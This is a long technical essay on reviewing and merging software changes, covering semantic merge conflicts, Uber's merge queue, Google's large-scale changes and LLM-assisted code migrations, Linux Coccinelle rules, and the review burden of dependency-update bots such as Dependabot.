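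The edits were also short. A hundred lines is well under SmartBear's limit, so the experiment tested whether it helps to separate two topics, not to divide a change that is too long to read. Di Biase and colleagues recommend splitting because they saw some benefits and no harm. They also cite an earlier trial by Tao and Kim, in which students did better on review tasks with split changes and took about as long. These results are reasonable support for keeping unrelated edits apart, but not for expecting reviewers to find more defects.

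### Two correct changes that crash together

Suppose the online shop has a function that looks up a discount voucher by its code. If a customer enters a code that doesn't exist, the function returns an empty voucher worth zero. A programmer decides that it should return nothing instead, so that the website can display "unknown code":

```
 def find_voucher(code):
-    return vouchers.get(code, EMPTY_VOUCHER)
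+    return vouchers.get(code)
```

The programmer checks all four places that use the function and makes sure each can handle getting nothing back. The reviewer checks them again and approves. Meanwhile, a colleague is adding a page for telephone orders, in a different file:

```
+    discount = find_voucher(code).amount
```

This line is also correct when its reviewer reads it, because the shared code still returns an empty voucher for an unknown code. Once both changes have merged, the first mistyped code on a telephone order crashes the page, because the program tries to read the amount of a voucher that isn't there. The reviewers weren't careless, since the fault arises only when the two changes are combined.

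If one person had written both edits as a single change, the reviewer would at least have seen them together, but might still have missed the fault. In Baum and colleagues' working-memory experiment, reviewers of a large change missed most of the calls that passed values in the wrong order.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Each of ten parts can clash with nine others, so there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and an eleventh part adds ten more. A team usually assigns a reviewer to each part but nobody to the pairs. Some faults appear only when three parts are combined. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) applies the same formula to several coding agents working on one codebase.

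Most pairs of changes are unrelated, so a team might check only those that edit the same file. Subramanian and colleagues found that only 7.4% of 577,045 pairs of agent-written pull requests open at the same time shared a file. Checking only those pairs would miss the voucher fault, though, because its two edits are in different files.

### Conflicts of text, build, behaviour and design

*Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013) classifies conflicts by the first step that fails. In a textual conflict, two people edit the same part of a file and the version control system, such as Git, can't combine their edits. In a build conflict, the text merges but the resulting code won't compile. In a test conflict, the program builds but fails its tests. A fourth kind passes every check but leaves the program with two incompatible designs.

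| Conflict | Example from the shop | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Two programmers edit the free-delivery line, one setting the minimum to 40 euros and the other to 60 | Git refuses to merge |
| Build | One programmer renames `find_voucher`, and another adds a call to the old name | The compiler, in languages that check names in advance |
| Tested behaviour | `find_voucher` starts returning nothing, and new code expects a voucher | A test that enters an unknown code |
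| Design | One programmer adds gift-card balances and another adds store credit, so a customer has two separate balances | A person who knows about both |

The programming language affects when a conflict appears. *Build Conflicts in The Wild* (da Silva, Borba and Pires, 2022) points out that a call to a function's old name stops a Java program from building, whereas a Python program fails only when a test or a user runs that line.

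Two developers can also create a conflict of behaviour by separately fixing the same problem. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) gives an example based on jsoup, a library for reading web pages. The code redundantly tidied up spaces twice, so two developers each removed one of the calls, but not the same one. The edits were on separate lines, so Git combined them without reporting a conflict, and the merged program no longer tidied up the spaces.

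Design conflicts may become more common as agents take on more tasks in parallel. Subramanian and colleagues studied 6,945 pairs of agent pull requests with nearly identical titles and found that 80% of the pairs had no file in common. Some of these pairs probably solved the same problem twice in different places, though similar titles don't prove it.

Telling agents not to interfere with each other's edits mainly prevents textual conflicts. *CooperBench* (2026), a test in which two agents build separate features, instructs them to share their plans early and agree on which lines each will edit. Dividing up the lines would not have prevented the voucher fault, but sharing the plans might have, if one agent had mentioned what the function would now return.

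### How often clean merges fail

Researchers have tried to count the merges that Git completes without a conflict but then fail to build or pass tests. In *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (2011), Brun, Holmes and colleagues repeated past merges in Git, Perl and the storage system Voldemort. In *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools* (2024), Schesch, Featherman and colleagues did the same for about 1,100 Java projects, using only merges where both sides had passed their tests. Da Silva and colleagues studied the build records of merges that developers had already shared. In *Detecting Higher-Order Merge Conflicts in Large Software Projects* (2020), Wuensche, Andrzejak and Schwedes examined SAP HANA, a commercial database with more than 30 million lines of code.

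| Study | Merges examined | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Brun and colleagues | 1,428 without textual conflicts | 24 failed to build and 109 failed tests (9.3% in all) |
| Schesch and colleagues | 2,905 without textual conflicts | 157 failed to build or failed tests (5.4%) |
| da Silva and colleagues | 57,065 of all kinds | 65 had build conflicts (0.1%) |
| Wuensche and colleagues | 14,270 for build conflicts, 1,489 for test conflicts | 0.41% had build conflicts, and none had test conflicts |

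People sometimes quote a much higher figure from the first study. The text gives 33% as the share of clean merges that led to build or test failures, but the study's table shows that 33% is the share of all *conflicts* that were of these two kinds. The failure rate for clean merges ranged from about 5% in Git to 34% in Perl. Some of those programs may already have been failing their tests before the merge.

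Schesch and colleagues excluded that possibility, so their 5.4% is the more reliable figure. It is probably too low for the projects they studied, because they counted a merge as correct if the tests passed, and in a sample of 100 projects the tests ran only 53% of the code on average. But a typical merge in their data combined branches with over 800 changed lines, and two 50-line pull requests would presumably clash less often.

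The low figures leave out conflicts that were caught earlier. Developers often discover a build conflict on their own computers and fix it before anyone else sees it, so the records that da Silva and colleagues used include only the conflicts that remained. At SAP, automatic checks had already rejected some conflicting changes. The search for test conflicts there also relied on an experimental tool that had found only 62% of the known build conflicts. Finding no test conflicts in 1,489 merges suggests that they were rare but does not rule them out.

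Names are the most common source of build conflicts. In 65% of the cases that da Silva and colleagues found, one developer had removed or renamed something that another developer's code used. At SAP, half the build conflicts came from a changed name or a change in what a function accepts or returns.

Build conflicts in the SAP data also tended to involve large changes. In 79% of them, the larger of the two changes touched more than 50 files, while 61% of ordinary merges touched ten or fewer. Many of these large changes were automated refactorings. A refactoring tool can rename a function throughout one programmer's copy of the code, but it can't update the new calls that colleagues are writing in their own copies. A mechanical rename may therefore break a colleague's work even if a reviewer was right to approve it quickly.

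For agent-written code, the available figures cover only textual conflicts. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of agent pull requests overlapped in time with others. When the researchers merged a sample of 747 pairs, 19.8% of those by the same agent conflicted, compared with 41.7% of those by different agents. Subramanian and colleagues caution that the sample deliberately included many pairs by different agents. When they compared pairs within the same projects, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Neither study built or tested the merged code, so neither measured how often agents' changes clash the way the voucher edits did.

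### Uber's merge queue

A merge queue can catch many of these faults because it tests each approved change together with the changes ahead of it. Uber built one called SubmitQueue after its shared code kept breaking. In one week before SubmitQueue launched, the code for Uber's iPhone apps passed all its checks only 52% of the time. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) also describes hundreds of changes that merged within minutes shortly before the release of a new app. Each had passed its tests alone, but together they made the app much slower. Engineers spent hours tracing the cause and had to block new changes in the meantime.

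Uber measured how this risk grows with the number of changes in progress. It counted a conflict only if the latest change worked alone and the earlier ones worked together, but combining them all broke the program. The probability of a conflict was 5% for two simultaneous changes to related parts of the code and 40% for 16.

The simplest queue tests one change at a time, which is far too slow for a large company. If a thousand changes arrive in a day and each takes 30 minutes to test, the last one waits more than 20 days. SubmitQueue therefore tests several possible combinations of changes at once. If changes A and B are waiting, it tests A, tests A and B together in case A passes, and may also test B alone in case A fails. Covering every possibility takes seven builds for three changes and 1,023 for ten, so SubmitQueue predicts which builds it will need and runs those first. It also identifies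 unrelated changes and lets them proceed separately.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report that Uber's shared code had always passed all its checks since the launch. Of 40 employees who answered a survey, 93% said this made them more productive. Atlassian's *Merge Queues* describes the same problem of pull requests that pass their checks separately but break the shared code when combined. Atlassian's queues cover more than 70 large codebases, and the company credits them with reducing such failures. Both companies are describing their own systems, but a queue that tests every combination before merging it should have this effect.

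This takes computing power and time, and large changes cause much of the waiting. At Uber, a small change that might conflict with a large one had to wait until the large one finished its tests. Juloori, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CI at Scale*, report that the system abandoned 40 to 65% of its builds partway through because newer changes had altered its predictions. Uber now lets a small change go first if it gets the same result with and without the large one. After Uber improved how the system chooses builds, its use of testing resources fell by about 53% and the 95th-percentile wait fell by 37%. Because a large change can delay other people's work, a size limit could help even if it did nothing for reviewers.

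A queue catches only the faults its checks test for. It will reject the second voucher change if the programmer wrote a test that enters an unknown code on the telephone page. That test passes when the programmer first runs it, because the old function returns an empty voucher, but fails in the queue once the first change is ahead of the second. Without the test, both changes merge. A queue would have stopped the slowdown at Uber only if one of the checks had measured speed, and it would accept two separate customer balances.

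### Remedies and what they cost

A short design document can prevent conflicts that no test would catch. Before writing code, the programmers agree on what the shared functions accept and return and which part of the program keeps each piece of information. A one-sentence note that `find_voucher` may return nothing would have warned the programmer who wrote the telephone page. The document takes time to write and read before any code exists, and someone has to correct it when the plan changes. It helps only the people who know that it applies to them.

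A team can name one reviewer to read every part of a series of changes. In GitHub's product search, that person would have seen prices change to cents in the first part and might have remembered this when reviewing the screen that displays them in the fourth. But the whole series then has to wait for one person, who would need more than four hours to read the 1,721 lines at 400 lines an hour. If other people also review the individual parts, most of that time is extra work.

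A final review of the combined diff lets the reviewer see the first and fourth parts together. Rereading all of it takes another four hours and recreates the large change that the team had split up. It is faster to check only what one part changes and another uses. Searching the combined diff for `price` takes a few minutes, provided the reviewer knows to look for it. The best time for this review is before any part merges, when the author can still correct the series itself. Reviewing the combined diff can also help against an author who deliberately spreads something harmful over several innocent-looking changes.

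But a combined diff contains only the parts of one series. If the two voucher changes came from different teams, neither team's final review would include the other's edit. A reviewer assigned to only one series would not see the other team's edit either.

Tests that exercise several components together don't have this limitation, because they run on everybody's changes. The shop could have a test that enters an unknown voucher on every page that accepts one. Such tests take time to write and maintain, and can be slow to run. At SAP, testing a change before it merges often takes several hours, and other changes merge in the meantime, so the result may already be out of date. Some tests also fail at random, which is why Schesch and colleagues ran every test five times. In a merge queue, a random failure can reject a good change and force the queue to retest the changes behind it.

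Developers can also look for conflicts before their changes are ready for review. Crystal, a tool by Brun and colleagues, checks every ten minutes for new work that other developers have saved, merges it in the background, and builds and tests the result. In the open-source projects they studied, textual conflicts lasted 3.2 days on average before anyone resolved them. Developers who learn of a conflict earlier still remember what they were doing, but the tests have to run far more often.

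Finally, a team can avoid working on related changes at the same time. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this using the histories of 97 projects. Doing one pull request at a time eliminated all cases in which two open requests edited the same file, but the work took 167% longer in the median project. Delaying only the requests that a model predicted would overlap avoided 92% of these cases and took 65% longer. Even that delay would have kept the two voucher changes apart only by luck, because they had no file in common.

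## Google's large-scale changes and reviewing the transformation

Renaming a function that thousands of programs use can mean editing tens of thousands of files while other people are working on them. Google calls this a large-scale change. In *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter of Google's book on its engineering practice, Wright defines it as a set of logically related edits that nobody can practically submit as one unit. Software generates nearly all of these edits, so reviewers can examine how it makes them instead of reading every line.

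### Why one edit becomes thousands of changes

A huge edit is harder to merge in a busier codebase. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) reports that Google had about nine million source files in 2015, and that people and automated systems together committed some 40,000 changes on a typical workday. If an edit touches 50,000 of those files and each of the day's other changes alters one file at random, about 220 of those changes will alter a file that the edit also touches, and each may cause a conflict. An edit to 25 files would overlap with another change only about once every nine workdays.

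Large changes are also harder to test. If an edit affects 10,000 tests and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs, about ten will fail even if the edit breaks nothing. Wright adds that the cause of a genuine failure is easy to find among 25 edited files but very hard among 10,000.

Because Google requires approval from the owners of the code, a single change to 50,000 files would have to wait for the slowest of perhaps hundreds of teams. If it then broke one program, Google would have to revert the whole change instead of one small piece.

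The pieces can merge in any order only if the program works while some files use the old code and others the new. To rename `get_user` to `find_customer`, as in the earlier example, a team first adds the new function and keeps the old name as a shortcut to it:

```
def get_user(id):
    return find_customer(id)
```

The team then converts the callers a few files at a time and deletes `get_user` once nothing uses it. Any calls to the old name that colleagues add in the meantime still work, which avoids the most common kind of build conflict.

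Projects differ in how large an edit can be before it needs splitting. Potvin and Levenberg praise Google's shared codebase for letting a developer rename something across hundreds or thousands of files at once, while Wright says Google gave up such sweeping edits long ago. Linux kernel developers still make them. In *Merge tag 'kmalloc_obj-v7.0-rc1'*, Kees Cook describes a script-generated edit to almost 20,000 function calls in 8,007 files, which he planned to send just before the project stopped accepting new work for Linux 7.0. If other work had altered some of those files, a maintainer could have run the script again instead of resolving the conflicts by hand.

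### How Google makes a large-scale change

At Google, a team that wants to make a large-scale change first writes a short document that explains the reason for the change, estimates how many pieces it will be split into, and answers the questions reviewers are likely to ask. The owners of the code being replaced check the plan, and then about a dozen experienced engineers discuss it. Google introduced this formal review in 2013 because its tools had made it easy for one engineer to create work for reviewers across the company.

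The committee seldom rejects a proposal. According to Wright, the exceptions were edits of very little value, such as converting British spelling to American, and dangerous ones, such as replacing every `NULL` with the newer `nullptr`. Chromium's *Chrome Large Scale Changes* requires a similar review for any edit that will be split into 30 or more pieces.

Next, a tool makes the edits. For C++ code, Google built ClangMR, which Wright, Jasper and colleagues (2013) describe in *Large-Scale Automated Refactoring Using ClangMR*. It combines the Clang compiler with MapReduce, a system that spreads work over many computers. The compiler works out the code's structure and what each name refers to, so ClangMR can rename one library's `get_user` without changing an unrelated function of the same name or a mention of it in a comment. A text search can't reliably tell these apart. Google's rule of thumb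 is that learning to use such tools takes less time than editing by hand when a change needs more than 500 edits.

Another system, Rosie, splits the result into pieces by project and owner. Files that have to change together, such as a function's declaration and its code, stay in the same piece. Rosie tests each piece, sends it to a reviewer and merges it after approval. It adds more reviewers if the first doesn't respond. According to Potvin and Levenberg, fewer changes went through Rosie in 2014 than in 2013 because of the formal review of plans.

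For each piece, Rosie runs every test that depends on the altered files, even indirectly. Most pieces affect fewer than 1,000 tests. Rosie ignores tests that have recently failed at random, so it misses any fault that only those tests could reveal. Wright says this is rare enough for people to deal with case by case.

Google used to send most pieces of a large-scale change to the local code owners, but the owners often gave them only a cursory look because they trusted the engineers behind the change. Now Google asks owners to review a piece only when their knowledge of the code is needed. The other pieces go to a global approver, who has authority over the whole codebase and knows what the edits should look like. The approver uses a tool that automatically approves every piece matching the expected pattern, and reads only the rest. After the migration, another tool warns anyone who tries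 to add the old code again.

Wright reports that Rosie can handle thousands of changes a day and that a few dozen engineers support tens of thousands of others. Google's largest series of these changes deleted more than a billion lines in three days, mostly from an obsolete part of the codebase that had moved elsewhere.

A more recent example is Google's work to make its server software run on Arm processors as well as x86, which it had mainly used before. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) counts 38,156 changes, of which 31,984 went through Rosie. The Rosie changes made up 84% of the total but only 14% of the roughly 700,000 lines, since many added a single line to a configuration file.

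Owners refused 5% of these changes for the first 300 or so software packages and 0.6% for the next 600. Later there were no refusals, but by then Google was approving the changes centrally, so the lack of refusals is weak evidence that the owners agreed.

### Checking a rule in Linux

Reviewers of a transformation examine the rule that produces the edits, the places where the rule shouldn't apply, and a sample of the results. This works only if they can predict the edits from the rule.

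Linux developers often write such rules for Coccinelle, a tool that finds and rewrites patterns in C code. They call the rules semantic patches. One example in the Linux kernel documentation's *Coccinelle* (2010) concerns functions that return either the address of some data or an error number stored as if it were an address. To pass the error on, programmers used to extract the number with `PTR_ERR` and turn it back into an address with `ERR_PTR`. A newer function, `ERR_CAST`, does both. The core of the rule is short:

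```
@@
expression x;
@@
- ERR_PTR(PTR_ERR(x))
+ ERR_CAST(x)
```

The second line lets `x` stand for any expression. In the kernel's encryption code, Coccinelle finds a match where `x` is `alg`:

```
   if (IS_ERR(alg))
-      return ERR_PTR(PTR_ERR(alg));
+      return ERR_CAST(alg);
```

The reviewer has to decide whether the two forms mean the same thing for every `x`. If they do, every edit the rule makes is correct, however many there are.

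A rule can also match code that the rule's author meant to leave unchanged. In *treewide: kmalloc() -> kmalloc_array()*, Cook describes an older conversion of calls that reserve memory. The call `kmalloc(a * b, gfp)` reserves `a` times `b` bytes. If the product is too large for the computer's number format, it can wrap round to a small number, and the program reserves too little memory. `kmalloc_array` guards against this by taking the two numbers separately.

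Cook tried to exclude fixed sizes such as `4 * 1024`, where the product is known in advance. But Coccinelle also converted fixed sizes that programmers had given names, as in this made-up example:

```
 #define ROWS 4
 #define ROW_SIZE 1024

-  buffer = kmalloc(ROWS * ROW_SIZE, GFP_KERNEL);
+  buffer = kmalloc_array(ROWS, ROW_SIZE, GFP_KERNEL);
```

This false match is harmless because the program still reserves 4,096 bytes. A more serious one could have occurred in the kernel's `tools/` directory, which has its own version of `kmalloc`. The rule would have matched calls to that version too, so Cook excluded the whole directory by hand.

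Reviewers also need to read the script, not just its description. Cook's message gives the replacement as `kmalloc_array(a * b, gfp)`, which still multiplies the numbers first and omits an argument the function needs. This is evidently a slip in the message, since that code wouldn't compile.

Sometimes an author can have the tool separate the doubtful cases. For another conversion, *treewide: Use struct_size() for kmalloc()-family*, a developer let Coccinelle make the edits and manually reviewed the non-standard cases, which were labeled "CHECKME". In the 2026 edit to almost 20,000 calls, Cook avoided the doubtful cases. In *Replace kmalloc with kmalloc_obj for non-scalar types* (Cook, 2026), he explains that his script skips calls that allocate memory for simple values, such as single numbers, because they need checking case by case.

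Google's Refaster tool makes refactoring rules for Java easier to read by expressing them as ordinary code. The rule's author writes one example of the code before the edit and one after, and both must compile (Wasserman, *Scalable, Example-Based Refactorings with Refaster*).

### What a sample can show

Suppose a rule makes 50,000 edits, and a reviewer checks 300 chosen at random and finds no errors. If 1% of all the edits were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but 1% of 50,000 is 500, so there could still be up to about 500 errors.

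Checking 3,000 edits without finding an error would lower that limit to about 50 errors, but at 30 seconds per edit it would take 25 hours instead of two and a half. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who notices only half of them and finds none in 300 edits can conclude only that the error rate is below about 2%, which allows 1,000 errors.

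Random samples often miss rare exceptions. If 40 of the 50,000 edits involve an unusual kind of code, a sample of 300 has a 79% chance of including none of them. It is better to group the edits by the form of the code they alter and check a few from each group, and also to check a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

Reviewers can read an entire diff and still miss faults that lie outside it. Google added the same line to many configuration files for Arm, so reading more copies of it would have revealed nothing. Yet Google had to roll back 1.8% of the applications in one part of that migration during early testing, and just under 0.8% in the final phase. It found the problems with tests and a monitoring system called CHAMP, which compares an application's errors and crashes on the two types of processor. If the application does worse on Arm, CHAMP stops it from running there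 and reports the problem to its owners.

Reviewing a rule and a sample is therefore justified when the same rule applies everywhere, reviewers know which code it covers, and tests can expose the exceptions. The `ERR_CAST` rule easily meets the first condition. The `tools/` directory shows why reviewers need to know which code a rule covers, and the Arm migration relied heavily on tests. If a team has few tests, a small sample of correct-looking edits is weak evidence that the program still works.

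### Language models that make each edit separately

Some migrations are too varied to automate with a short rule. Google Ads stored many of its numeric IDs in 32 bits, which allows values up to about 2.1 billion, and had to convert them to 64 bits as it began to run out. An earlier manual conversion of one kind of ID took about two years. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers used a language model to help convert 39 kinds in twelve months.

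The paper gives the example of a toy shop where the first bit of a toy's ID shows whether the toy is recent. The program reads that bit by shifting the number 31 places. In a 64-bit ID, it has to shift 63 places:

```
-  return firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31);
+  return firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 63);
```

The old line still compiles after the ID changes, so the compiler won't report the mistake. A rule that replaced every 31 with 63 would damage unrelated code. A person or a model has to determine what this particular 31 is for.

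Google's system first uses an index of the codebase to find every reference to the ID, then references to those references, up to five steps away. It gives the model a whole file, a short instruction and the lines that probably need attention. The model tries each file three times. The system discards attempts that, for example, only change spacing, don't build or fail the tests, then picks one of the rest at random.

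Over the year, the developers submitted 595 changes. The model alone wrote 36% of them, and a developer edited the model's version in another 38%. Developers wrote the remaining 26% without it. Ziftci and colleagues also report 93,574 "edits", which are counted in characters, not places altered. The model made 69% of them.

The developers estimated that the system halved the total time compared with earlier manual migrations. They didn't time the work, and they had helped improve the system through their feedback. The share of edited characters that the model wrote is also weak evidence for the estimate, because typing is a small part of such a migration.

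One of the three developers read all the edits in each change before sending it to the owners of the code, who came from 149 teams. This review was worthwhile because developers had to correct 229 of the 443 changes that the model had started. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) similarly report in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* that in most cases a person had to undo at least some of the model's edits for the ID migration.

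The tests were less independent than they would be for an ordinary rule, because the model was also told to put large IDs into them. If it overlooked both the 31 and the test, the old test would still use a small ID and could pass.

The model did better on a simpler task, in which Google used it to convert 5,359 test files from JUnit 3, an old Java testing library, to JUnit 4. The conversion took three months and changed more than 149,000 lines. About 87% of the code the model wrote entered the codebase unchanged.

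*A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration from TensorFlow to JAX* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which several agents cooperate to move machine-learning models from TensorFlow to JAX, two toolkits for building such models. One agent plans steps of at most a few hundred new lines, another groups and assigns them, and a third writes and tests the code. Conventional software, rather than an AI model, identifies dependencies within the code. The system made migrations 6.4 to 8 times faster than manual work.

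*Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that, for each converted part, the JAX system also searches for the input that makes the results of the old and new code differ most. This is a much stronger check than reading the code, but the search can miss the worst input, so Rogers and Ranganathan go too far when they say it mathematically verifies that the two are equivalent. Experts also review the converted code.

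Another Google system, ECO, uses a model to find and fix inefficient code. It has made over 6,400 changes, and more than 99.5% of them worked in production, according to *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026). The changes average about four lines, and each goes through automatic checks and human review.

### Why reviewing a prompt is not enough

With the `ERR_CAST` rule, a reviewer can work out each edit before running the tool. They can't do this with a prompt, even though a single prompt can also produce thousands of edits. Part of the prompt for the ID migration read "Update the code and respective references properly." A reviewer can agree with this instruction and still not know what the model will do with the 31 in the toy example.

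The model may also give different answers to the same prompt. Ziftci and colleagues used a fixed version of the model and set its randomness to zero, but the results still varied between runs. Sometimes the model only reformatted the code or made irrelevant edits. Perfect repeatability would help with debugging, but even then reviewers couldn't predict the edits by reading the prompt.

A random sample gives the same statistical guarantee whether a rule or a model made the edits. If 300 sampled edits are all correct, the error rate is probably below 1% in either case. When a reviewer finds an error in a rule's edits, the author can add an exception to the rule and compare the old and new results to confirm that nothing else has changed. But rerunning a model with a reworded prompt, or switching to a new version of the model, may alter edits that were already correct, so the reviewer needs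 a new sample.

### Letting the model write the rule

A team can keep much of a language model's flexibility by having the model write a rule that ordinary software then applies. Ziftci and colleagues cite one such system, MELT, which uses GPT-4 to derive rules for updating Python code from examples in pull requests. Reviewers can read the rule, run it on a sample and test the exceptions, just as they would if a colleague had written it. The model may still write a bad rule, but the mistake is easier to find and correct because the rule repeats it wherever the same pattern appears.

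This works less well when a rule needs so many exceptions that nobody can follow it, which is why Google decided that a purely rule-based conversion of the JUnit tests was infeasible. Some migrations are partly suited to rules. In Google's move from one Java date and time library to another, many functions have a direct replacement, so a rule can change `Duration.millis()` to `Duration.ofMillis()`. The old library's `Interval` has no direct counterpart, and replacing it may require changes to the program's logic. A team could use a rule for the first kind of edit and a model for the second, with a person reading each of the model's edits.

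Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, describe another way to limit what the model does. In a migration of C++ projects, the model reads the old build file, which tells the computer how to assemble the program, and lists its contents in a fixed format. Templates written in advance then produce the new file. Correcting a mistake in a template once fixes it for every project. In a separate migration of Python packages, which varied much more, the model wrote the edits itself.

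| | C++ build files | Python packages |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what writes the new code | Fixed templates, using data the model extracts | The model |
| Checks before review | Build and tests | Packaging rules and basic start-up checks |
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision after at least two months | 57.7% | 67.7% |

The better C++ results can't be attributed to the templates alone, because those projects were more alike, their pull requests had already passed the projects' own tests, and a part-time engineer helped with reviews. The model's work was also sometimes useful even when a pull request was rejected. Of the 51 Python projects whose owners rejected a pull request, 34 later made the move themselves, and 14 of these reused most of the model's edits.

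Most pull requests in both migrations received no decision. The work wasn't urgent, and the owners had to review, test and deploy each change for benefits that were small and distant. Corchero and colleagues concluded that generating better changes would have made little difference to these numbers. Google's JUnit team had faced the same bottleneck, and limited how many changes it generated each week so that reviewers could keep up.

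## Limits on open pull requests, from dependency bots to Apache DataFusion

Simple changes can overwhelm reviewers in open-source projects too. For about a decade, bots have sent these projects requests to update dependencies (the outside libraries and tools a program relies on). People using coding agents now add many more requests. Limiting the size of each change doesn't help when the changes are already small, so some projects limit how many requests can be open at once.

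### Sixty two-line requests a month

Suppose the online shop uses a library that displays calendars, and the library's developers release a version that fixes a bug. A bot notices the release and opens a pull request:

```
-  "date-picker": "4.2.0"
+  "date-picker": "4.2.1"
```

By convention, an increase in the last number of a version means a bug fix, in the middle number new features, and in the first number a change that may break existing code. If the shop has 60 dependencies and each has one release a month, the bot opens 60 requests a month, or about three every working day. At ten minutes each, they take someone ten hours a month.

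The diff is tiny, but it leaves out everything that changed inside the library, which could be thousands of lines. The reviewer has to rely on the shop's own tests and on the release notes. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, did not supply release notes in 24.8% of the requests studied. Dependabot can also show how often other projects' tests passed after the same update, but only 3.4% of the requests included this figure.

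### What the bots achieved and how much work they made

*Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 2,578 JavaScript projects that had received pull requests from Greenkeeper, an early update bot, with 1,273 that used no such tool. Projects with the bot upgraded their dependencies 1.6 times as often as those without a tool. But projects that only displayed a badge showing whether their dependencies were out of date upgraded 1.4 times as often, so some of the difference may come from the kind of team that adopts these tools.

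Developers merged only about a third of Greenkeeper's requests. Tests failed on about a quarter of them, and developers sometimes merged an upgrade and undid it two or three days later. Some of the seven Greenkeeper users who answered a survey wanted the bot to combine several updates in one request. They complained that library developers sometimes release several versions in a row, each triggering another request. One popular library had several releases within minutes because its developers had forgotten to remove some debugging code and then a stray comma.

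Greenkeeper also opened an issue report, an entry in a project's list of problems, when a new version seemed to break the project's tests. Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues (2023), in *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, analysed 93,196 of these reports. These reports made up about half of all issue reports in the projects that used the bot, and 42% in the projects with more issues.

Many of the reports were false alarms. After opening a report, Greenkeeper usually restored the old version of the library and ran the tests again. If the new version had caused the failure, the tests should then have passed, but they still failed in more than two-thirds of these attempts, or more than half of all reports. The usual cause was a different problem, such as a badly configured test system or a test that was already failing. Relying on developers' comments to identify false alarms would have found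 far fewer, since developers commented on only 9.3% of the reports.

Dependabot's requests fared better. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) covered requests in 2,904 JavaScript projects to replace library versions that had known security holes. Developers merged 65% of the requests they had dealt with, usually within a day. A second study, by He and colleagues, covered about 500,000 ordinary updates in 1,823 projects. Developers merged 70% of these, and the median time to merge was about four hours.

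| Study | Requests | Merged | Projects included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirhosseini and Parnin | Greenkeeper, all updates | About a third | Had received at least one request |
| Alfadel and colleagues | Dependabot, security fixes | 65% | Had received at least one security request |
| He and colleagues | Dependabot, ordinary updates | 70% | Had merged at least ten Dependabot requests |

The rise from a third to 70% doesn't prove that the bots improved, because the study by He and colleagues left out every project that had merged fewer than ten of Dependabot's requests, which removed the teams that ignored it. An unmerged request also isn't always a refusal. Alfadel and colleagues found that Dependabot had replaced about half of the unmerged security requests with newer ones, and that developers had already made the update themselves in another 30%. Only 3.2% failed because of the project's tests.

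There is reasonable evidence that Dependabot keeps software more up to date. A study by He and colleagues of 613 JavaScript projects found that dependencies were on average 49 days behind the latest release when the team adopted the bot and 25 days behind three months later. The average had fallen by a similar amount in the three months before adoption, so the teams were evidently already catching up. But the study also found a sudden drop at the time of adoption, which is harder to explain without the bot.

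The burden varied a lot between teams. In the survey by He and colleagues, 31% of developers agreed that Dependabot often opens more requests than they can handle, while 47% disagreed. Some said it depends on the number of dependencies and how often libraries in a particular programming language change. Teams often set a high limit at first and later lowered it. Over a third of the configurations allowed more than the standard five open requests, but 62.5% of the changes teams made to the limit after their first three months lowered it. One developer allowed only one request at a time.

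By early 2022, 206 of the 1,823 projects (11.3%) had stopped using Dependabot. Only 27 gave a reason; nine complained of too many notifications and seven of having no way to group updates. The number of independent decisions was smaller than 206, because 26 of the removals happened together in octokit, GitHub's family of programming libraries. Most of the teams still wanted automatic updates, and 122 of the 206 projects switched to Renovate, a competing bot with more settings. *Dependency management bots in open-source systems* (2022) found that 77% of the projects it studied had tried more than one bot, and that noise was one of the factors developers discussed when adopting or removing them.

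The bots have changed since these findings. Greenkeeper shut down in 2020, and Dependabot now offers grouping, the feature that developers in the survey most often requested. Dependabot still opens many pull requests, however. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) counted 95,516 in 1,462 popular projects between July 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 65 per project, or six to seven per project each month.

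### Caps, schedules and groups

A project controls Dependabot through a settings file. In this example, the shop asks for weekly updates, allows three open requests, and groups the minor updates to tools that only its programmers use:

```
version: 2
updates:
  - package-ecosystem: "npm"
    directory: "/"
    schedule:
      interval: "weekly"
    open-pull-requests-limit: 3
    groups:
      programmer-tools:
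        dependency-type: "development"
        update-types: ["minor", "patch"]
```

GitHub's *Dependabot options reference* lists what happens if the project leaves these settings out:

| Setting | Ordinary updates | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Most requests open at once | Five | No limit |
| Grouping | One request per dependency | One request per dependency |
| Delay after a release | Three days | None |
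| Schedule | The project must choose one, from daily to yearly | As soon as GitHub reports a security hole |

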